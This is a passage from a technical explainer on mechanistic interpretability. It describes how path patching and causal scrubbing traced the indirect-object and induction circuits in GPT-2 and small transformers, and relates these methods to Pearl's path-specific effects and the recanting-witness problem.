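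The link from sender to receiver that Wang and colleagues call direct includes every route that runs only through MLPs, because the third pass recomputes the MLPs. Head 9.9 (head 9 of layer 9, counting from 0) can reach the logits through any combination of the last three MLPs, including none, which makes $2^3 = 8$ routes. Eight MLPs lie between head 0.1 and the values of a head in layer 8, so there are 256 routes. All of these routes stay at one token position.

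These routes matter. When Wang and colleagues replaced the output of one MLP at a time with its average, only the first MLP made much difference. Replacing the other eleven together lowered the logit difference from 3.56 to −1.1, so the model preferred the wrong name. The circuit they drew contains only attention heads, and its arrows include whatever the MLPs contribute without showing it separately.

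### From the logits back to the names

In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model has to produce the name at the last token, "to". Patching the link from each head at this position to the logits gave large drops for heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0. These heads attend mostly to "Mary", with an average weight of 0.59. Wang and colleagues suspected that the heads copy whatever name they attend to. To test this, they computed what each head would write if it attended fully to a given name. That name was among the five highest-scoring tokens in over 95% of cases, compared with less than 20% for an average head. They called the three heads name movers.

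Patching head 10.7 or 11.10 instead raised the logit difference. These negative name movers also attend to names, but they lower the logits of those names. Wang and colleagues speculate that this hedging helps the model avoid high loss when its prediction is wrong.

Wang and colleagues next investigated why the name movers attend to "Mary" and not "John". The name movers' values seemed only to copy tokens, and "Mary" comes too early in the sentence for its keys to hold much information about the task, so they examined the queries at "to". Four heads (7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10) lowered the logit difference when patched into the name movers' queries. Patching all four together shifted the name movers' attention from "Mary" towards the first "John". They called these four S-inhibition heads, with S for the subject, John.

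The S-inhibition heads attend mainly to the second "John" and could be passing on the repeated name, the position where it first occurred, or both. To separate these signals, Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of all four heads with outputs from altered sentences. Inverting a signal makes it point to Mary instead of John. The resulting logit differences were as follows.

| | Position signal kept | Position signal inverted |
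|---|---|---|
| Name signal kept | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Name signal random | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Name signal inverted | 1.77 | −3.16 |

Inverting the position signal is enough to make the model prefer "John", but inverting the name signal is not. The six results roughly fit the sum $2.31p + 0.99t$, where $p$ is 1 or −1 for the position signal and $t$ is 1, 0 or −1 for the name signal. The position seems to be relative, because lengthening the text before the sentence without changing the distance between the two Johns left the logit difference at 3.57.

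Since the S-inhibition heads do not attend to the first "John", something else must supply its position. Patching the S-inhibition heads' values at the second "John" pointed to four heads. Two of them, 0.1 and 3.0, attend from the second "John" to the first, and Wang and colleagues called them duplicate-token heads. The other two, 5.5 and 6.9, attend to "went", the token after the first "John", as induction heads would. In a text of the form A B … A, an induction head at the second A attends to B and raises its logit as the next token. Here the induction heads seem to signal the position of the first "John" instead, but Wang and colleagues did not work out how. Altering the position signal in the outputs of the induction and duplicate-token heads reproduced at least 88% of the drop caused by patching the S-inhibition heads. Changing the repeated name but not its position reproduced less than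 8%.

An induction head can recognise "went" as the token after "John" only if the position of "went" already contains information about "John". Patching the induction heads' keys at that position identified heads 2.2 and 4.11, which attend mainly to the previous token.

Wang and colleagues also patched the keys of the S-inhibition heads, which added three heads with less clear attention patterns. Head 0.10 resembles a duplicate-token head, and heads 5.8 and 5.9 resemble induction heads. Heads 0.1 and 3.0 also had an effect through the keys, but in the opposite direction to their effect through the values. Patching a whole head would have merged the two effects into one number.

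The table lists all 26 heads, including eight backup heads found in a further experiment. The last column gives the circuit's logit difference after averaging out the whole group, compared with 2.62 for the intact circuit in the same measurements.

| Group | Heads | Active at | Receiver in the trace | Logit difference without the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name movers | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | "to" | Logits | 2.11 |
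| Negative name movers | 10.7, 11.10 | "to" | Logits | 4.07 |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | "to" | Queries of name movers | 0.24 |
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | Second "John" | Values or keys of S-inhibition heads | 0.60 |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Second "John" | Values or keys of S-inhibition heads | 0.97 |
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | "went" | Keys of induction heads | 1.31 |
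| Backup name movers | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | "to" | Logits, once the name movers are gone | 0.81 (six of them and the name movers) |

Bayat Makou, Böge and colleagues (2026), in *MURANO*, repeated parts of the trace with new software. The same three name movers and two negative name movers had the strongest effects on the logits. The results one step further back matched the original less well. Patching the S-inhibition heads into the queries of 9.9 and 10.0 lowered the logit difference by 28.9% and 22.8% of the gap between the reference and counterfactual inputs, but patching them into the queries of 9.6 raised it by 4.9%. Wang and colleagues had patched the queries of all the name movers together, and a combined drop can hide an increase through one head.

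### What a drop shows, and the backup heads

A large drop in the fourth pass shows that a route matters when the rest of the model runs on the reference input. A small drop is harder to interpret, because other heads may be able to perform the same function.

Wang and colleagues ran into this problem when they checked for missing name movers. They averaged out all three at once, expecting the behaviour to collapse, but the model's logit difference fell by only 5%. In Bayat Makou and colleagues' version of this test, the difference rose slightly, from 3.484 to 3.520. Wang and colleagues then repeated the path patching to the logits with the name movers still removed. Heads that previously had only slight effects were now the main contributors, and head 10.7, previously a negative name mover, now contributed to the correct answer.

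Wang and colleagues kept eight of the new contributors, using an effect of 2% as the cutoff, and called them backup name movers. Only four of the eight behave much like ordinary name movers. Of the other four, two attend equally to both names and copy both, one prefers the first "John", and one attends to the second "John". Wang and colleagues suggest that the backup heads result from dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, but they did not test this.

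Removing the name movers hardly changes the output, but patching any one of them along its direct route changes it a lot. The results differ because path patching freezes the other heads, while removal lets later heads adjust. Path patching therefore measures what the name movers contribute in the intact model rather than the effect of removing them.

### Testing the circuit as a whole

Patching routes one at a time also cannot show that the listed routes are enough to produce the behaviour. Wang and colleagues tested this separately by removing whole nodes. They mean-ablated every head outside the circuit, taking a separate average for each sentence template to preserve the grammar. By their criterion, a circuit $C$ is faithful to the model $M$ if $|F(M) - F(C)|$ is small, where $F$ is the average logit difference. The gap was 0.46, so the circuit kept 87% of the model's average logit difference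 of 3.56.

A smaller circuit of 13 heads did better on this measure, coming within 0.1 of the full model. It left out the negative and backup name movers and the three heads with unclear attention patterns. Presumably, leaving out heads that hurt the correct answer offset leaving out heads that help it. Matching the model's average score is therefore weak evidence that a circuit includes everything the model uses.

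Wang and colleagues added a criterion for this, which they call completeness. If the circuit is complete, removing any set of heads $K$ from both the circuit and the model should leave them with similar scores. They measure the mismatch as

$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|.$$

If a model has two identical mechanisms, a circuit might include only one of them. Removing that mechanism from both the model and the circuit leaves the circuit with nothing, while the model still works using the other mechanism, so the mismatch is large.

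The 26 heads form about 67 million possible sets, too many to test. Random sets and whole groups of heads gave small mismatches for the 26-head circuit, but clearly larger ones for the 13-head circuit. Wang and colleagues then built sets greedily, at each step sampling ten of the remaining nodes and removing whichever one changed the circuit's score most. These sets produced mismatches of up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's original logit difference, and the 13-head circuit did about as badly. One of the sets combined two name movers, two induction heads and a previous-token head. The circuit is therefore incomplete in some way that involves several of its groups, but Wang and colleagues could not say what is missing.

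Their last criterion, minimality, requires every head in the circuit to be needed. A head passes if removing it changes the logit difference after some set of other heads has been removed. Every head passed with a change of at least 1% of the original logit difference. This standard is lenient, since the experimenter may choose a different set for each head and the change may go in either direction. For example, removing head 9.6 after the other two name movers raised the circuit's logit difference from 1.91 to 2.11, and this counts as evidence that 9.6 is needed.

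The faithfulness test also did not restrict which of the 26 heads it kept could influence which others. Variengien, one of the co-authors, later used causal scrubbing to test the circuit as a set of paths, feeding sentences with other random names into every path outside it. The circuit kept 50% of the logit difference when all MLPs were allowed, and 22% when only the direct links between its heads were allowed. The results varied widely between sentences, with standard deviations larger than the averages.

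Variengien gives two reasons for the gap between 50% and 87%. First, values from another sentence disrupt the model more than averages do. Second, in the node test, the name movers at "to" could read the induction heads' correct output at the second "John", a connection not in the circuit diagram. Variengien still thought the circuit was probably one of the best small sets of paths for describing the behaviour, but concluded that many other paths matter too.

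### Sentences designed to mislead the circuit

If the model finds the answer by discarding the repeated name, repeating both names should cause more errors. Wang and colleagues tested this by inserting a short sentence such as "Mary had a good day" between the words that introduce John and Mary and the words in which John gives something away. The average logit difference fell to 1.23, and the model ranked "John" above "Mary" in 23.4% of cases. When the added sentence named John instead, the model ranked the wrong name higher in only 0.4% of cases, which rules out the extra sentence itself as the cause. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have thought of these examples without knowing the circuit.

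The result also counts against Wang and colleagues' summary of the circuit as an algorithm that removes repeated names and outputs the one that remains. When both names are repeated, the algorithm has no name left to output, but the model still preferred the right name about three times out of four. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior* (2024) followed this up with prompt variants on which the algorithm should fail, and found that GPT-2 small could still do the task, using all the components of the original circuit with some additional input edges. So the heads that Wang and colleagues located seem to be involved more widely, but the three-step description of what they compute is too simple.

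Averages hide failures on ordinary sentences too. In *GPT-2 Sometimes Fails at IOI*, ronakrm ran GPT-2 small on about 9 million sentences, covering every combination of names, places and objects in one word order of the original templates. The model scored the wrong name higher in 1.35% of them, and the failures were unevenly spread. When Lisa gave something to Katie, the mean logit difference was only 0.02. All the path effects in the trace are averages over random names, so we can learn little from them about pairs like this one.

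### The same procedure in later models

Tracing backwards from the logits works on other models and tasks. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) reports a similar trace in the larger GPT-2 medium, where patching the queries of its mover heads led to three inhibition heads. The three most important mover heads were also important in a task about the colours of objects.

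Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, used the procedure to study how models keep track of objects in boxes. A prompt describes the contents of seven boxes, adds an instruction such as "Put the watch in Box 1", and ends with "Box 1 contains the". If Box 1 already held a peach, both "peach" and "watch" are correct continuations. The counterfactual input has the same structure but different objects. They traced one circuit for objects from the initial description and another for objects added later. Their score was the change in the log probability of the relevant object.

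Each circuit has four groups of heads. Working back from the output, these are:

- heads at the last token that attend to the object and raise its logit;
- heads at the last token that tell them where the object is;
- heads at the box number in the question, which pass on that position from an earlier mention of the box;
- heads at the earlier mention, which link the box to its object.

At each stage, Tang and colleagues ranked the heads by their average effect over 200 examples and cut the list where the effects levelled off. For added objects in Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, this gave groups of 14, 2, 10 and 7 heads, or 33 in total. They then tested the circuit by replacing the outputs of other heads with averages. It was not accurate enough, so they enlarged the groups one head at a time until it reached 90% of the full model's accuracy. The final groups had 16, 4, 12 and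 9 heads, or 41 in total.

The 90% is therefore a stopping rule. Reaching it means that a circuit of that size can reproduce most of the behaviour, but does not independently confirm the heads that path patching first selected. The figure also applies only to the first object named, on examples where the model got that object right. When Gemma-2-2B had to list everything in the box, it was fully correct only about 1% of the time.

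In the larger CodeLlama-13B, the two circuits shared few of the heads in the group that links boxes to objects. When Tang and colleagues swapped this group between the circuits, the circuits kept more of their performance than when any other group was swapped. Different heads can evidently do the same job, which comparing only the lists of heads would not have shown.

Tang and colleagues found no comparable circuit for instructions to remove an object. After such an instruction, the model has to avoid naming the removed object, and patching is poorly suited to tracing the absence of an output. Suitable counterfactuals are also hard to write, because changing the objects can easily produce an instruction to remove something that was never there. They turned to other methods, which suggested that the model marks the object as removed everywhere, regardless of which box the instruction names.

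In a related study, *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, Oh and Demberg (2026) initially selected too many heads. They had models answer questions about boxes whose contents had been swapped, and traced five groups of heads back from the output, keeping a fixed number at each stage, between 10 and 50. They then discarded heads that contributed less than 1% when removed along with various sets of others. In the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, 38 of 672 heads survived, and none came from the group furthest from the output. On separate examples, with the outputs of all other heads replaced by averages, the circuit's accuracy was 0.89, compared with 1.00 for the full model and 0.34 for random sets of 38 heads. In both studies, path patching ranked the candidate heads, but a test of the whole circuit was needed to decide how many to keep.

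## Testing a whole set of paths: induction heads

Wang and colleagues built their circuit one path at a time and tested it as a whole only at the end. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues instead started with an existing explanation of a behaviour, listed every path it allows, and fed a counterfactual input to all the other paths at once. When the explanation scored badly, they enlarged the set of allowed paths in steps and tested it again.

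The behaviour was induction, which means continuing a repeated pattern as it went before. Given only "N", GPT-2 predicts common continuations such as "athan" and "ancy". Given "Nathan and Mary went to the store. N", it gives "athan" a much higher probability.

### The textbook explanation and its paths

Elhage and colleagues explained induction using two attention heads in different layers. One example in the path-patching paper is a song lyric containing "I missed you so bad I missed you so", which the model correctly continues with "bad". Here $j$ is the position of the first "bad" and $i$ is the position of the last "so". The simplest version of the explanation has three steps.

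1. A previous-token head attends from $j$ to $j-1$ and adds to the residual stream at $j$ the information that the token before it was "so".
2. In a later layer, an induction head at $i$ forms a query from "so". The query matches the key at $j$, so the head attends from $i$ to $j$.
3. The head's value at $j$ comes from the token "bad", and its output raises the logit of "bad".

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested this on a small model with two attention layers of eight heads each and no MLPs. Its position embeddings enter only the queries and keys, so they never reach the residual stream. The researchers found the relevant heads from attention patterns on "Mr. Dursley, Mrs. Dursley, Dudley Dursley", in which the surname splits into "D", "urs" and "ley". Head 0.0 attended mainly to the previous token, while heads 1.5 and 1.6 attended to the token that had followed an earlier occurrence of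 the current token.

Layer 1 is the last layer, so the text can influence the output of heads 1.5 and 1.6 only through their queries, keys and values. The textbook explanation therefore becomes a claim about each of the three:

- the value at $j$ depends only on the token at $j$, by the skip connection around layer 0;
- the query at $i$ depends only on the token at $i$, also by the skip connection;
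- the key at $j$ depends only on head 0.0, which for now may use any token up to $j$.

In the full lyric this allows 15 paths: one for the value, one for the query and 13 for the key. If the key's paths could also go through the other seven heads of layer 0 and the skip connection, the key alone would have $8 \times 13 + 1 = 105$ paths.

The researchers ran the test on the first 300 tokens of each of 100,000 OpenWebText web pages held out from training. They included the loss in the graph and measured the absolute change in loss at each token. For the baseline, they fed a random other text to every path through heads 1.5 and 1.6 and kept the reference input everywhere else, which changed the loss by 0.702 per token on average. A hypothesis that scores 0% is therefore as bad as the claim that the two induction heads don't matter. The other six heads in layer 1 keep the reference input throughout,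 so the scores don't measure whether those heads also help with induction.

### Two rounds of repair

The textbook explanation scored 28.2%. The table lists this result and those for the larger sets of paths that followed. The value, query and key columns each report a test that restricts only that input of the two heads.

| Set of paths | Value | Query | Key | Query and key together | All three |
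|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial (textbook) | 64.1% | 48.7% | 53.3% | – | 28.2% |
| Positional | 86.2% | 72.6% | 55.8% | 52.5% | 48.6% |
| Three-token matching | – | – | – | 59.5% | 55.2% |
| Final | – | – | – | – | 73.5% |

Every part of the textbook explanation failed to some extent. Even the claim about the value, that the heads simply copy the token they attend to, left more than a third of the effect unexplained.

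Barez and colleagues write that a previous-token head and an induction head together are sufficient for induction in a small two-layer model. This is compatible with a score of 28.2%, because two such heads can produce the pattern even if only part of what these particular heads do on ordinary web text goes through the textbook paths. The score measures the size of that part.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues made the first repair after noticing that several heads in layer 0 often attend from a token to itself. When a head does this, its output is a linear function of that token's normalised embedding, and an induction head could learn to use that output alongside the embedding. They therefore allowed eight more paths for the query, from the token at $i$ through each head of layer 0, and did the same for the value at $j$. To calculate the query, they ran layer 0 on a spliced text with the reference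 token at $i$ and counterfactual tokens everywhere else. The score rose by 22 percentage points for the value and 24 for the query.

The key improved by only 2.5 points. The researchers had let all eight heads of layer 0 carry the token at $j-1$, but they had also removed the paths from earlier tokens, because head 0.0 seemed to ignore those tokens. They concluded from the small gain that the earlier tokens were useful after all.

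Another head, 0.6, attends to several recent tokens, which suggested that the induction heads match longer stretches of text. In the lyric, "missed you so" appears before the first "bad" and again at the end. The next set of paths let the key use the three tokens before $j$ and let the query use the three tokens ending at $i$. Three tokens was the shortest window that did well. The full score rose from 48.6% to 55.2%, so longer matches account for some of the missing effect but leave a large part of it unexplained.

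Longer matches also matter in GPT-2 small, though not for every induction head. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports that head 5.1 specialises in longer matches, and that its direct contribution to the correct token's logit rises sharply once the repeated stretch is long. The contribution of head 5.5, an induction head in the indirect-object circuit, stays about the same at any length.

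### Finding the errors token by token

By this stage the set contained every path that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues thought induction needed, yet 45% of the effect was still unexplained. They suspected that the heads were also doing something else. To find out what, they took one text at a time and calculated, for each token,

$$\mathbb{E}_{x_c}\left[L(G_H(x_r, x_c), y_r) - L(G(x_r), y_r)\right],$$

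where $L$ is the loss, $y_r$ the token that actually comes next, $G$ the original model and $G_H$ the patched one. They call this path patching attribution. It averages over many counterfactual texts for a single reference text. Because it keeps the sign of the difference, it shows whether patching made the prediction of that token worse or better. The price is that increases and decreases under different counterfactual texts can cancel.

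They applied this to head 1.5, patching all the paths through it that the three-token set leaves out. One of the texts was an article about the musician Jon Batiste, who had played at the Newport Folk Festival and the Newport Jazz Festival. At the second "Newport", the original model wrongly predicted "Folk" by induction. The patched model was worse at induction, so it had a lower loss on "Jazz". Tokens such as "Bat" and "Newport" were more informative. When these had already appeared in the article, the patched model tended to predict them less well than the original model did, even if the tokens just before them matched nothing earlier.

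Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues proposed that head 1.5 combines induction with a second heuristic they call parroting, which is that a word that has appeared once is likely to appear again. The head could do this by attending to each earlier token in proportion to how often such tokens repeated in the training data, then copying the tokens it attends to. Its attention patterns fit this idea. In one text, it attended to "Brazil" and "UFC" from many different positions.

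To separate the two behaviours, they scored the three-token set on two selections of tokens. One contained cases where induction tends to help. The other, the repeats subset, contained tokens that had already occurred in the text, excluding the 200 most common tokens. The percentages in the last row are calculated from the two rows above.

| | Full dataset | Induction subset | Repeats subset |
|---|---|---|---|
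| Average unexplained effect | 0.244 | 0.219 | 0.777 |
| Effect of the baseline | 0.432 | 0.907 | 1.444 |
| Proportion explained | 44% | 76% | 46% |

The baseline for the full dataset is 0.432 here, compared with 0.702 earlier, probably because this test, like the attribution, patches only head 1.5. Its percentages are therefore not comparable with the earlier ones. The three-token set does much better where induction helps than on repeated words, as expected if the parroting idea is right. However, the proportion explained on repeated words is no lower than on the full dataset, although the absolute error is more than three times as large.

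A head that parrots attends to a token based on what that token is, so its key at $j$ must depend on the token at $j$. In the textbook explanation, the key only has to represent the token at $j-1$. Adding the paths from the token at $j$ to the key of head 1.5, both through layer 0 and around it, raised the score for both heads from 55.2% to 73.5%.

### How much the final score supports

The low first score is the firmest result of the series, and later refinements can't change it. The test showed that paths outside the textbook explanation carry most of what these two heads contribute on web text, even though that explanation was clear and widely accepted.

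The evidence for the final set is weaker. More than a quarter of the effect remains unexplained, and the researchers chose each addition after seeing where the previous set had failed. The gain from the last step also fits more than one account of what head 1.5 does. In *Causal scrubbing results on induction heads*, Redwood Research suggested that induction heads might respond to a repeated pattern only if the token to be copied is of a certain kind. Such a head would also need the token at $j$ in its key, so letting that token through would raise the score whether the head parrots, filters or does both.

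The post describes earlier tests on what appears to be the same model, with the same three heads. Redwood Research scored only tokens after which induction tends to help, and compared average losses instead of averaging absolute differences. The textbook explanation scored 35% on this measure, while its claims about the value, key and query scored 90%, 79% and 51% separately. The key claim scored higher than the later one even though it was stricter, allowing head 0.0 to pass on only the previous token. Redwood Research notes that the scores fall when all tokens count. Some researchers who had written about induction heads had predicted a score of about 35%, so specialists already regarded the textbook version as a simplification.

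Redwood Research's refinements also illustrate a trade-off between a high score and a specific claim:

| What the hypothesis allows | Score |
|---|---|
| Textbook paths | 35% |
| Layer 0 heads also pass on the current and previous token, by their average attention | 62% |
| Queries and keys may use the last three tokens | 76% |
| Heads 0.0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 run without restriction for queries and keys | 91% |
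| As in the third row, but for queries 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 act as if they attended only to the current token | 86% |
| The same, with a rule for when 0.0 departs from the previous token | 89% |

The researchers were not satisfied with the 91%, because they had reached it by letting four heads do whatever they normally do. Three of these heads attend to every earlier copy of the current token. In layer 0 all copies have the same value, so the output is nearly what it would be if the head attended only to the current token. Redwood Research tested this by splitting each head's output into that idealised output and an error term, then computing the error term from another text. This more informative claim scored lower. The rule for head 0.0 in the last row covers cases such as "I've", where the head attends from "ve" to "I", skipping the apostrophe.

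### Extra paths in other induction circuits

Automated searches for induction circuits have also found paths beyond the textbook ones, or left something out. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* describes a search over the 305 edges of a two-layer Redwood model, probably the same one. The search used 40 sequences and scored only the tokens that complete a repeated pair. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) tested the resulting circuit statistically. Removing any edge of the circuit hurt performance more than removing randomly added edges usually did. With the whole circuit removed, the remaining model's performance had no detectable relation to the full model's, although 40 sequences might be too few to detect a weak one. But the circuit predicted the right token better than the full model on only 3% of inputs, whereas an equivalent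 circuit would do so on about half. A circuit can therefore consist entirely of useful edges and still lack part of what the model uses.

The extra paths may not be due only to the variety of web text, which could lead heads to take on other functions. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) reports circuits from two five-layer models that solve an artificial two-step induction task. After greedy pruning, both circuits contained the four units that the standard construction needs. One had three additional units and the other had one, and these raised accuracy by using several routes through the residual stream at once.

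The dependence on previous-token heads, however, seems to carry over to larger models. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) reports that removing eight such heads from Pythia 1B reduced accuracy on artificial induction sequences from 4.05% to zero, while removing eight matched random heads resulted in 4.40%. This is only weak support because accuracy was so low to begin with.

### Which heads use the number

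Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also applied path patching to the prompt about an organisation's estimate, in which GPT-2 has to continue the text after a number from 0 to 100 and a hyphen. The models seem to favour continuations that are somewhat larger than the first number, and round ones, especially if the first number is round too. To find the heads that use the first number, the researchers tested each head in turn, feeding the counterfactual input to every path through it and the reference input to everything else, including the MLPs. They measured the mean KL divergence over 100 pairs of prompts.

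They did this for the 144 heads of GPT-2 small and the 1,200 of GPT-2 XL, and compared two ways of making the counterfactual input. Replacing the number with another number implicated fewer heads than adding noise did. Noise can turn the number into an input that the network no longer processes as a number, so it also disturbs heads that detect numbers, as heads 5.6 and 6.1 in GPT-2 small seem to do.

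The contrast is much greater when all the heads receive the altered input. Noise lowers the probability of a numerical continuation from 88.1% to 26.9%. Substituting another number leaves that probability at 88.1% but changes the output more overall, with a KL divergence of 3.108 compared with 2.328 for noise. The model still predicts a number, but one that fits the altered prompt rather than the original.

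For heads 5.6 and 6.1, one can separate the effect on whether a number follows from the effect on which number follows.

| Head | Noise: all continuations | Noise: numbers only | Other number: all continuations | Other number: numbers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 0.025 | 0.006 | 0.011 | 0.008 |
| 6.1 | 0.017 | 0.004 | 0.003 | 0.002 |

With noise, the divergence falls by about three quarters when only numerical continuations are counted, which fits the idea that these heads mostly help to recognise numbers. The case for leaving them out of the explanation is stronger for head 6.1 than for head 5.6, because 5.6 has a small effect on the choice of number under either treatment. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues concede that they cannot tell which treatment is more accurate without knowing the true mechanism.

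### Building a hypothesis greedily

For induction, the researchers had to devise each new set of paths themselves, but for the number prompts they tried a simple automatic procedure. They ranked the heads by the KL divergence from the single-head tests and added them to the important set in that order, testing the whole set after each addition. In GPT-2 small, keeping only heads 9.1 and 8.8 recovers 72.8% of the effect, and keeping eight heads recovers 98.0%. Every hypothesis also treats the MLPs as important. They can process the number freely, but only a head can move it from its own position to the hyphen, where the model makes its prediction.

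Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues regard the procedure as a quick starting point and expect better search methods to outperform it. Testing heads one at a time can rank a head too low if other heads back it up, but the 98.0% does not depend on the ranking being right, since it comes from patching the other 136 heads together. The result shows that eight heads are enough for these prompts. This is a much narrower claim than the one about induction, because the prompts differ only in a single number.

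## Why the effects of separate paths do not add up

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues chose heads for the number prompts by ranking them by the effect of patching each one alone. This ranking is a reliable guide to the combined effect of several heads only if their separate effects add up. These effects do not add up even in the small network with $f_0(x) = 2x$ and $f_1(z) = z^2$.

With 1 as the reference input and 2 as the counterfactual, patching the path through $f_0$ and then $f_1$ moves the output from 12 to 28, a change of 16. Patching the path that skips $f_0$ but goes through $f_1$ gives $(2+2)^2 + 2 + 1 = 19$, a change of 7. Patching both gives $(4+2)^2 + 2 + 1 = 39$, a change of 27, which is 4 more than $16 + 7$. The extra 4 is the interaction, which arises because the effect of each path depends on the value the other carries.

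### Effects along chosen routes

*Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013; dating from 2001) defines effects along separate routes for systems where those effects need not add up. In the earlier example, a drug causes headaches, for which patients take aspirin. Suppose the drug works only in combination with aspirin, aspirin does nothing by itself, and a patient takes aspirin only when on the drug. The total effect of the drug is recovery.

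The natural direct effect is what the drug does if aspirin stays at the level the patient takes without the drug. That level is zero, so the drug does nothing. The natural indirect effect is what happens if the patient goes without the drug but takes as much aspirin as the drug would have led to. That does nothing either, so the whole recovery comes from the combination. With $x$ for the drug, $x^*$ for no drug, $Z$ for aspirin intake and $Y$ for recovery (1 or 0),

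$$\mathrm{NDE} = Y(x, Z(x^*)) - Y(x^*), \qquad \mathrm{NIE} = Y(x^*, Z(x)) - Y(x^*).$$

Pearl proved that the total effect equals the indirect effect minus the direct effect of the reverse change. Here, that direct effect comes from stopping the drug while keeping the aspirin. The patient then no longer recovers, so the direct effect is $-1$ and the total is $0 - (-1) = 1$. In a linear system, a change and its reverse have equal and opposite effects, so the direct and indirect effects add up to the total.

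Holding aspirin fixed is one way to isolate a direct effect, but this method does not work for an indirect effect because the direct route has no variable to hold fixed. Pearl instead changed the inputs to each variable. For a path-specific effect, each variable receives the changed values along the selected edges and the original values along all others. For the path through $f_0$ and $f_1$, this gives 28, the same as the treeified graph.

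### The recanting witness

Measuring a natural direct effect in people would require giving patients the drug together with the amount of aspirin they would have taken without the drug. Nobody can learn that amount without observing the same patient in both conditions. Researchers usually assume instead, roughly, that people's aspirin intake in one condition is unrelated to how they would respond in the other. In *Graphical models for mediation analysis*, Steen and Vansteelandt (2018) stress that no experiment can check this assumption.

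For some paths, even this assumption is not enough. Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005), in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, give the example of AZT, an AIDS drug that can cause pneumonia. Pneumonia affects survival directly, and it also leads doctors to prescribe antibiotics, which affect survival. Suppose we want to know how AZT would affect survival if antibiotic use stayed as it would be without AZT. Pneumonia must then take its value with AZT on the direct route to survival, and its value without AZT on the route through antibiotics. Avin and colleagues call such a variable a recanting witness. In general, a variable is a recanting witness if the changed input reaches it and some but not all of its routes to the outcome belong to the selected paths.

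No set of experiments can determine a path-specific effect when there is a recanting witness. The proof compares two models of a variable $R$, whose value depends on a treatment and on which of three equally common types a person belongs to.

| Type of person | Model 1: $R$ without → with treatment | Model 2: $R$ without → with treatment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 → 1 | 1 → 1 |
| 2 | 1 → 0 | 1 → 0 |
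| 3 | 1 → 0 | 0 → 0 |

In both models, $R$ is 1 for two thirds of people without treatment and for one third with it. Since nobody can observe the types, every experiment gives the same results for both models. Suppose $R$ affects the outcome by two routes. The outcome is 1 if either route carries a 1, and otherwise a coin toss decides it. Now suppose one route carries the value $R$ takes with treatment and the other carries the value it takes without treatment. In model 1, everyone has a 1 on one of the routes, so the outcome is always 1. In model 2, people of type 3 have a 0 on both, so the outcome is 1 with probability 5/6.

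A neural network has no hidden types, because its weights and the input fix every activation. An experimenter can run it on both inputs, save both values of a component and send each value to a different reader. This matters for transformers because, as *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) points out, their skip connections guarantee a recanting witness for every component one might patch. In the small network, $f_0$ is a recanting witness when we patch the path through $f_0$ and $f_1$, because it sends 4 to $f_1$ and 2 to the final sum.

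The patched output of 28 can be computed, but it describes a state that the network never enters by itself, because no input makes $f_0$ send both of those values at once. Statisticians disagree about whether such quantities are worth estimating, and some have proposed alternatives. *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (2020) limits mediation analysis to questions that future randomised trials could answer. Its theory is closely tied to Pearl's except where there is a recanting witness.

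Le, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *On the magnitude, sign and ranking of recanting-twin path-specific effects*, examined a substitute that researchers can estimate from population data. Along one route, it replaces a person's own value of the witness with a random draw from that variable's distribution. In simulations of 320 settings, the substitute differed in sign from the original effects in 5% to 43% of cases and ranked the paths differently in 15% to 56%. Gong and Zhu (2021), in *Path-specific Effects Based on Information Accounts of Causality*, instead redraw the background factors when they send a changed input along one path.

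For a fixed pair of prompts, a network has no random values to redraw, so both alternatives reduce to the ordinary patched run. The result still depends on what the other paths carry, but in a network we can measure that dependence.

### Splitting an effect with four runs

Vaidyanathan and colleagues compare four runs, one for each combination of reference or counterfactual values for a component and for everything that bypasses it. The last column shows the outputs when the component is $f_0$ as read by $f_1$ and the bypass is the skip connection into $f_1$. The two paths that avoid $f_1$ keep the reference input in all four runs.

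| Bypass | Component | Output | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | Reference | $Y_{rr}$ | 12 |
| Reference | Counterfactual | $Y_{rc}$ | 28 |
| Counterfactual | Reference | $Y_{cr}$ | 19 |
| Counterfactual | Counterfactual | $Y_{cc}$ | 39 |

Noising, which starts from the reference run, measures what Vaidyanathan and colleagues call the natural indirect effect, $\mathrm{NIE} = Y_{rr} - Y_{rc}$. Denoising, which starts from the counterfactual run, measures the pure indirect effect, $\mathrm{PIE} = Y_{cr} - Y_{cc}$. The interaction is the difference between the two:

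$$\mathrm{INT} = Y_{rr} - Y_{rc} - Y_{cr} + Y_{cc}, \qquad \mathrm{NIE} = \mathrm{PIE} + \mathrm{INT}.$$

In the example, the natural effect is $-16$, the pure effect is $-20$ and the interaction is 4. The effects are negative because the reference values lower the output. The total effect of $-27$ is the sum of the pure indirect effect, the interaction and a pure direct effect of $Y_{rc} - Y_{cc} = -11$.

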